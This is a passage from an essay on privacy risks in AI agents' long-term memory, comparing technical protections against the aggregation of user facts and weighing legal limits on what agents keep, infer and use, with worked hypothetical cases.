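Later designs try to reveal even less about the user. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) starts with the least revealing version of a request and adds detail until the answer is good enough. The paper found that people could usually reveal far less than they do and still get a good answer. But the search measures how little is needed, and trying many versions of every request would slow down a working agent.

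Telling an agent to use only the data it needs is less reliable than restricting its access, because the agent can still reach everything else. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models that browse the web for users, such instructions only partly reduced disclosure and made the agents complete fewer tasks. Adding a check when the agent submitted information removed most of the remaining unauthorised disclosures without further reducing task completion.

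Goel and colleagues think this control belongs in the memory system rather than the agent. An agent will use whatever helps it finish its task, and if several agents share one store, the least careful one limits how safe the user's information is. In their tests, policies on what the memory system could release reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the agent less helpful.

A cruder method is to retrieve only memories whose meaning is close to the user's request. When Pulipaka and colleagues set a strict threshold, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which made memory almost useless. Having a language model choose the memories worked better. Failures from irrelevant memories fell to 31%, while failures to use a helpful one rose from 19% to 27%.

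### Five protections on the same test

Most of these results come from different tests, so it is hard to compare them. Yang and colleagues compared five protections on MemJoin, their test of secrets spread across several sessions, using the A-Mem and MemGPT memory systems:

- **Privacy instruction:** the model receives detailed guidance on sharing as little as possible, with a warning about combining records.
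- **Masking:** software hides personal details such as names, places and dates, or makes them vaguer.
- **Removing linking cues:** software relabels shared names and codes, as in the experiment described earlier.
- **One record only:** the model receives the single most relevant record instead of up to five.
- **Output filter:** a different and more capable model checks the finished answer, and deletes parts of it or replaces it with a refusal.

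| Protection | A-Mem: secrets disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | A-Mem: refusals | MemGPT: secrets disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed | MemGPT: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 13.9% | 20.1–20.2% | 7.2% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 5.2% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 33.9% |
| Removing linking cues | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% | 1.4% | 20.6% | 18.5% |
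| One record only | 0.0% | 13.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.9% | 0.3% | 28.1% | 13.0% |

Masking lowered A-Mem's completion rate from 20.2% to 5.2%, so it completed about three quarters fewer tasks. The rate was low even without masking because the agent used a small model and the tasks were hard.

Masking and the one-record limit both ended disclosure because the model needed the service, the place and the date to disclose a complete secret, and it never received all three. The one-record limit might still fail to protect a secret that a single record could reveal.

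The privacy instruction roughly halved disclosure for MemGPT and Mem0 but barely helped A-Mem and MemoryBank. With MemGPT, refusals also nearly doubled. Even the unprotected model had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts, so these figures show the effect of a longer, more specific one. A company can't assume that an instruction that works with one memory system will work with another.

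Removing linking cues is the most direct way to limit aggregation, because it is meant to remove only the connections between facts. It cut disclosure by more than half with little change in completion, but refusals rose sharply. In more than a quarter of cases, the edited records were missing at least one of the three details, so some of the protection came from losing facts.

The output filter looks best partly because of how completion was scored. It almost ended disclosure, but the rise in completion came from 84 of the 288 tasks, which counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, the same details the filter removes. Averaged across all six memory systems, completion of these tasks rose from 21.4% to 54.8%. On the other 204 tasks, completion went from 13.6% to 12.0%, a change that could be chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%.

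Yang and colleagues also gave the filter a description of what each recipient was allowed to know and which types of information were off limits, but Ana's agent would have to work this out every time it wrote to someone. The test counted only complete disclosures, so an answer that hinted at the secret would have passed.

All five protections changed what the model received or sent, but none changed the memory store, so a thief who copied the store would get the same records with or without them.

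### Training a model to hold back

Companies can also train a model to judge what is appropriate to share. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested this on CIMemories, which measures how many facts about a user leak as an agent completes more tasks. After 48 tasks, a small model had leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld. With the training, it leaked less than 5%.

Yang and colleagues tested another model on MemJoin, with and without similar training. With A-Mem, the untrained version disclosed 6.9% of secrets. Asking it to reason about whether the information was appropriate to share cut this to 2.1% without reducing performance on the 204 ordinary tasks. The trained version, given the same prompt, disclosed 1.0% but completed only 5.9% of those tasks, compared with 11.3% before training. Most of the reduction in disclosure therefore came from the prompt. Training might be more worthwhile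 in a larger model that can better tolerate some loss of ability.

### Ana's four requests under three designs

Suppose Ana makes her four requests at least a month apart, and the clues are independent, as in the earlier calculation. Without any protection, an agent that could read all her records when she asked for the letter would estimate the probability of treatment at 71%.

| Design | What the agent can combine when she asks for the letter | Probability of treatment | What Ana loses |
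|---|---|---|---|
| Records expire after 30 days | The letter | 11% | The agent forgets to keep 3 p.m. free |
| Separate compartments for work, travel and shopping | The slot and the letter | 11% | The agent can't use what it knows from one area in another |
| Output filter | All four requests | 71% | The agent may cut something she wanted to include |

If the agent's notes have expiry dates, it loses the record Ana relies on most. Its note that the slot is weekly expires after a month, and a colleague books a meeting at three. The agent would also have to find the bus again, but that would take only a few seconds. Ana could ask it to keep the note about the slot permanently.

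With compartments, the agent keeps the slot for Ana's appointment free, but it can't use the appointment time to choose a bus unless she tells it. It might also book a work dinner at a wine tasting, because it can't see the alcohol-free wine in her shopping records. The agent could avoid this by asking to check those records before it books the dinner. It would ask only when a task crossed from one area to another, so Ana would get far fewer questions than if it asked before saving every fact.

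Ana loses the least on an ordinary day with the output filter. The agent remembers everything, and the filter removes any mention of treatment from her letter. But if Ana decides to tell the employer that she took time off for her health, the filter might delete that too. It might also leave in a sentence about needing regular afternoons off, from which the employer could infer that she is in treatment.

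Compartments seem the best of the three designs for Ana, if the agent asks before combining facts from different compartments. They keep her useful records and stop the agent from accidentally reading the bus, the wine and the letter together. They would protect her from thieves and lawyers only if each compartment had its own key, since anyone who could open all three could combine the facts.

### Limiting who can reach the record

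Two other designs leave the record whole but reduce the number of people who can read it. One is to keep the memory store on the user's phone or computer. The provider then has nothing to search, sell or hand over, and a criminal has to break into one device at a time instead of stealing millions of people's records at once. When Google moved Location History onto users' devices, it no longer had that data to search in response to geofence warrants.

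The main drawback is that a personal device can run only fairly small models. If the agent sends text to a larger model elsewhere, the company running that model receives some of the record. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on the user's device that checks what is on the screen before the agent sends it out. The program scores each item for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then removes sensitive items that aren't needed, such as a private notification or a login code. In tests on realistic web pages, this substantially reduced leaks while keeping what the agent needed to act. But the program scores each item separately, so over several months it could let the agent send out Ana's bus, wine and letter one at a time.

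Local storage also makes the user responsible for backups. If Ana loses her phone and it held the only copy, her agent loses years of memory about her. If she keeps a copy online, its safety depends on who holds the encryption key.

The other design is confidential computing, which protects data on a company's servers while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a server normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and the company can then read them. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the program and its data in a sealed area that the rest of the server can't read. Before sending any data, the user's device can request a signed statement from the processor identifying the program running inside, and send nothing if it is the wrong program.

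Running a large model inside a sealed area of a processor lets it work on private records without giving the company's employees access to them. Users still have to trust the processor's maker, and somebody has to check that the approved program doesn't copy the data elsewhere. The protection is strong, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from these sealed areas. Faults and abuse are also harder to investigate, because the company can't look at what happened.

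Neither design stops an agent from combining facts or telling someone the result. The small model that Yang and colleagues used could run on a good laptop, but it still revealed secrets. Ana's agent could keep every record on her own computer and still mention her treatment in the letter to an employer.

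## Should rules limit what an agent keeps, infers or does with it?

A company can build an agent that deletes old records or keeps data about different parts of a user's life separate, but a company that profits from the data has little reason to do so. Lawmakers could limit what agents keep, what they infer, or what companies and agents do with the data and inferences. Existing data protection law already limits all three to some extent.

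Each kind of rule fails in a case that another handles well. The best combination is probably to make agents forget one-off requests by default, restrict which conclusions they can save, and strictly limit whom they can tell.

### Limits on keeping

A limit on keeping data might require an agent to delete a bus search once the user has caught the bus. Its great advantage is that nobody can steal, demand or misuse a record that no longer exists.

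In a 2013 essay in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2021), Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans listed five dangers that begin when a company collects data: breaches, snooping employees, unwelcome new uses, government access, and people becoming afraid to speak or act freely. They argued that a company's own policies can fully prevent only the unwelcome new uses, because the company doesn't control the other dangers. In one of their examples, a Google engineer spied on teenagers' chats and contact lists and used what he learned to manipulate them.

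Even a company's promise about new uses of data may not hold if the company fails. Brookman and Hans cite Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer data. If the provider of Ana's agent failed, the agent's memory stores might be the provider's most valuable remaining asset.

A limit on how long an agent keeps information is also fairly easy to test. An auditor can plant a fact, wait until the deadline has passed and ask the agent for it. If the agent can still produce the fact, the company has broken the rule, but the company may have kept a copy somewhere even if the agent can't.

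The main objection is that such a rule also deletes useful and harmless records. Frazier and Joseph imagine someone who tells an agent to forget her peanut allergy, then months later asks it to order lunch. It orders a spring roll with peanut sauce, and she ends up in hospital. A rule could make an exception for allergies, but most of what it deleted would still be harmless. Under the assumptions used earlier for Ana, for every person in treatment for alcohol dependence who asks for a bus to a medical building, about 12 others ask for a different reason.

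Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls laws that limit only sensitive data a dead end. Ordinary facts so often reveal sensitive ones that a law covering everything revealing would cover nearly all personal data, and he thinks most organisations are already breaking laws of this kind.

Users could choose the categories themselves. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 people about times they had wanted an AI to forget something. The researchers sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual legal lists. They then built FENCE, which lets a user choose categories once. If a later conversation falls into one of them, the assistant can use the information for the current task but saves nothing from it unless the user makes an exception.

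FENCE helps people who realise only after sharing something that they don't want the assistant to remember it. Temporary chats in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't help them, because users have to choose that mode at the start. Fifteen people who tried FENCE found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, but they were likely to welcome it because all of them had previously wanted an AI not to keep something.

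The software that enforces such choices also makes mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested a memory system on 12 user policies. It let through up to 15 of 96 forbidden facts and lost 164 of 1,056 permitted ones. Even perfect software would miss clues like Ana's if it checked one conversation at a time.

### Limits on inferring

Ana might not mind her agent keeping the bus search if the agent never drew conclusions from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law focuses too much on the data companies collect and too little on how they evaluate people. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over inferences than over other personal data.

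They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation, or if it is hard to verify and somebody uses it to make an important decision. Before drawing such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose
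- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Suppose the company that runs Ana's agent wanted to infer health problems from shopping and travel to choose adverts. It would have to explain why buying alcohol-free wine is fair evidence of a health problem, and why an advertiser should benefit from that inference. It would also have to report how often its inferences were right, which for users like Ana might be less than half the time.

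People could also contest an inference afterwards. If a company wrongly concludes that Jessie owns her home, she can prove that she doesn't. Jade can't disprove a prediction that she will default on a loan within five years. She could argue that the company used irrelevant data or overlooked something, but it would not have to change the prediction.

Wachter and Mittelstadt point to a precedent in German law on credit scoring, which applied from 2010 but is no longer in force. The law required companies to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from basing a prediction only on someone's address.

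*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a stricter view. In its example, a woman gives her name and address for a loan, and an agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. The paper argues that this unsolicited inference is unlawful under Indian law, even if nobody discriminates against her, because nobody told her that her data would be used for that purpose. India's data protection board has not yet ruled on the argument. Taken literally, the requirement would be hard to comply with, since a model that reads the name "Maria" can hardly avoid associating it with a woman.

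The hardest problem is that a capable model can repeat an inference whenever it has the facts, as the model did with raw transcripts in Yang and colleagues' test. Deleting a note that Ana is "in treatment for alcohol dependence" achieves little if the agent still has the facts about the bus, the wine and the letter. If the model makes the inference without recording it, a regulator may find no evidence of it.

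The right to reasonable inferences works better for planned inferences than for accidental ones. A lender that builds a credit score knows what it is predicting and can justify the prediction in advance. Meta could also try to justify its instruction to Muse to infer goals that users haven't mentioned. But no company could list in advance everything an agent might notice while reading an inbox.

Users also want some inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people often found conclusions drawn from their own ChatGPT histories interesting or useful. They objected to ones that felt creepy, misrepresented them, went beyond the purpose for which they had shared the information, or reached outsiders. The paper recommends separate controls over drawing an inference, keeping it and passing it on. Regulators could enforce the last two much more easily, because they can inspect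 what an agent saved or sent.

For this to work, an agent has to record where each memory came from. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that agents with long-term access to a person's life distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. *Always-On Agents* reviews the public documentation of current products and finds that users can usually edit memories or turn memory off, but can rarely see how the assistant derived a memory.

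*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) suggests that before a workplace agent shares a stored result, it should check whether the person asking could have produced that result from data they are allowed to see. Under this test, Ana's employer could not receive a conclusion based on her shopping. However, the paper's guarantee covers only results calculated from named, logged columns of data, so it doesn't cover a model's guess from a few messages. The method also takes four to eight times as much storage.

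### Limits on use

A limit on use lets an agent remember and infer, but restricts what anyone may do with the results. In an example from New America, an agent detects that its user spends more impulsively when her calendar is overbooked. Such a limit could let the agent warn her before a large purchase, but forbid the provider from telling a shop when to send her an offer. If the agent had to delete the pattern, or never look for it, she would lose the warning too.

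Solove argues that lawmakers should make protection proportionate to harm and risk, because they can't decide how to regulate data just by looking at the data. This fits aggregation well, because a request for a bus is trivial in a transport company's logs but could be damaging in Ana's memory store. He would apply the same test when companies collect or transfer data, so his proposal is broader than a limit on use. A regulator who followed him could restrict what a company keeps if holding it was dangerous enough.

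Bambauer (2024), in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, also wants the law to manage risks. She compares using data to driving. People can drive without one another's permission, but the law holds them responsible for the harm they cause by driving badly. She wants lawmakers to forbid some uses of data, create safe harbours for others, and set standards for judging new ones. An agent that used an old hotel booking to plan a trip could be in a safe harbour, while a landlord who bought conclusions about tenants' health could be breaking the law.

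Limits on use are hard to enforce because somebody has to notice when a company breaks them. Jarin and colleagues spent about 400 hours over two months collecting roughly 3,800 conversations from five assistants, but they could see only what the assistants wrote, so they could not tell whether a company had used a memory to choose which job advert to show someone. A regulator with access to the company's systems could investigate, but even then a slightly worse recommendation is hard to recognise.

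Companies also have a financial reason to push against limits on how they use personal data. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks that without strong privacy protections, companies will find it hard to resist making money from the information their systems hold. She adds that the more information a system has about someone, the more naturally it can prompt them to share further private details.

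A limit on use also doesn't stop a thief who has the record, and a court order may override it. If a regulator waits for evidence of harm, companies may already have been building these records for years. So far there is little documented harm from combining facts in an agent's memory. That justifies waiting if such harm is rare, but not if it is common and hard to detect. Supporters of limits on what an agent keeps would rather give up some convenience now than wait to find out which is true.

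### Should informed users decide for themselves?

The main alternative to all three rules is to explain the risks and let users choose. A regulator can't know what each user wants from an agent. One person with epilepsy may want it to consider her condition in every plan it makes, while another may want it to forget she ever mentioned it. Frazier and Joseph raise the possibility of letting users put whole areas of life off-limits, such as finance, health or intimate relationships.

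Researchers found that users had less control over what companies stored than they had been promised, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It also reports that the phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove argues that people lack the time and expertise to make privacy decisions for every organisation that handles their data. Their choices also affect other people's privacy.

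Bambauer has a more basic objection. She argues that giving an owner a veto makes sense when the owner knows best how to use the thing and the owner's choices don't cause significant problems for others. She thinks this is almost never true of information. Ana, for example, couldn't have known what her bus search would later help to reveal.

A supporter of user choice could fairly reply that regulators don't know what the bus search will reveal either, and that Ana at least knows what she is afraid of. The law should probably set a cautious default that users can relax. Ana could tell her agent to keep restaurant bookings for ten years, but she couldn't consent on her sister's behalf to a profile of her sister. She would also need to see the records. Goel and colleagues recommend that people view and manage their memories directly instead of relying on the agent to describe them.

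### Taking a memory elsewhere

A user who dislikes her provider's rules can't easily leave if her new agent has to start from nothing. Frazier and Joseph compare this to the time before phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, when the nuisance of changing numbers discouraged people from switching. A provider may also claim to own the insights its system drew from a user's data. Wachter and Mittelstadt explain that the right to move data under European law is much weaker for inferences, so a user might be able to take her messages but not what the agent learned from them.

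The new agent might also misread what it receives. In Frazier and Joseph's example, one agent notes that a user likes emails to get to the point quickly, and another takes this to mean that she ignores niceties. They suggest that regulators could require the old agent to write a handoff document or answer the new agent's questions, perhaps thousands of them. But the old agent's provider might train it to explain things badly to the new one, and the old agent might pass on an employer's secrets along with the user's preferences.

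Portability can also make aggregation worse. A handoff document puts the most revealing parts of someone's record into one short file, which a thief could read in minutes. It could also carry a false suspicion about Ana's drinking to a second company. Any rule on portability should therefore let users read and edit the document before it is transferred. Limits on what an agent keeps avoid this conflict, because an agent that has stored less about its user is easier to replace.

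### The rules in three cases

The table compares simple versions of the three rules in Ana's case and in two harder ones.

| Rule | Ana's letter | Signs of a stroke | A friend's pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records when the task is done | Best of the three, with an exception for the weekly slot | May remove what the agent needs to notice a change | Fails, because the user wants to keep her friend's messages |
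| Draw no health conclusions unless the user asks | Leaves the revealing records in place | Blocks the warning | Best of the three, if it covers what the agent looks for, saves and says |
| Don't use the record against the user or tell outsiders without permission | Keeps treatment out of the letter but doesn't stop a thief | Best of the three | Protects the wrong person |

### Ana's letter

Ana needs her agent to remember the weekly 3 p.m. slot, but not the bus or the wine. She loses very little if the agent deletes those two records, and deleting them protects her from her employer, a thief and an opposing lawyer. Banning the agent from making inferences would protect her much less, because anyone who obtained the records could still draw the conclusion.

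Supporters of limits on use would say this gives up too much. The wine record could help the agent choose a suitable place for Ana's work dinner, and a rule against telling her employer would still keep the letter safe. Their argument is stronger if they trust the provider's security and its lawyers. Ana could also settle the matter by asking the agent to remember that she doesn't drink.

### Signs of a stroke

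Suppose an agent notices that a user has started mistyping words and has missed two appointments since breakfast, which could be signs of a stroke. Research gives some support for inferring brain function from typing. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* explains that a phone can record the timing of key presses and the number of automatic corrections without recording the text, and suggests that these might give early warning of brain dysfunction. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* describes a study that estimated people's "behavioral age" from the timing of screen touches. Recognising a stroke as it happens would be much harder.

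Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose 10 out of a million users have a stroke on a given day, and the agent catches 9 of them but also raises a false alarm for one in a thousand healthy users. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but any rare emergency has the same problem.

If an agent infers even a 1% chance that its user is having a stroke, it should ask him at once whether his face or arm feels weak, and tell him to call an ambulance if so. But nobody should raise his insurance premium because of that inference. A limit on use works best here because it can allow the warning and forbid the premium increase. The user could also name someone for the agent to contact if he doesn't reply, since a stroke may leave him too confused to answer.

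A flat ban on health inferences would prevent the stroke warning. The right to reasonable inferences would not necessarily prevent it, because the company could justify the warning in advance by its benefits and publish its error rate. A limit on what the agent keeps might not prevent it either, because a stroke is sudden and a month of average typing speeds might be enough for comparison. But a strict limit would stop the agent from recording how its user types, since it doesn't need that to book meetings.

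People who want to limit what an agent keeps would point out that an insurer or a court might later demand the typing history. They could accept the feature if the timings stayed on the user's phone and he had to switch it on. The main disagreement is over whether the feature should be on by default. If it is off, people who never open their settings will miss a warning that could save their lives. If it is on, the agent will monitor the health of people who never asked it to, some of whom would rather not know.

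### A friend's pregnancy

Ana's friend Mia writes that she can't come skiing after all, turns down an invitation to a wine bar and asks whether Ana knows of any larger flats. Ana's agent reads the messages and infers that Mia, who doesn't use the agent, is probably pregnant.

A limit on what the agent keeps doesn't help, because the messages are part of Ana's correspondence and she has every reason to keep them. A limit on use that protects only the user doesn't help either, because an agent that suggested a present for the baby would serve Ana well while revealing news Mia had not yet shared. Letting the user decide has the same defect, since the choice would be Ana's rather than Mia's.

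A limit on inferring works best, provided it applies to what the agent does with its guess. The model may inevitably detect the pattern, but the company can stop it from searching for such patterns, saving a note about Mia's health or mentioning the guess to Ana. Little is lost, because if Ana is cooking dinner for her friends, the agent can still suggest that she ask all of them what they can't eat, and Mia can decide how much to say.

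Bambauer might well disagree. She points out that American law has traditionally let people observe and gossip about one another, and has intervened only when someone behaved outrageously. Ana could easily guess the news herself, and nobody would think she had wronged Mia. On a harm-based view, the law should intervene only if the guess reached someone who could hurt Mia, such as her employer, or if the company used it to advertise to her.

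That is a good defence of Ana, and of an agent that notices something without recording it. It is weaker for a company that keeps a page on Mia, as Muse's instructions would have it do, and records her pregnancy there. If Mia later miscarries, Ana will know not to mention the baby, but the page may still list a due date that Mia has no way to remove.
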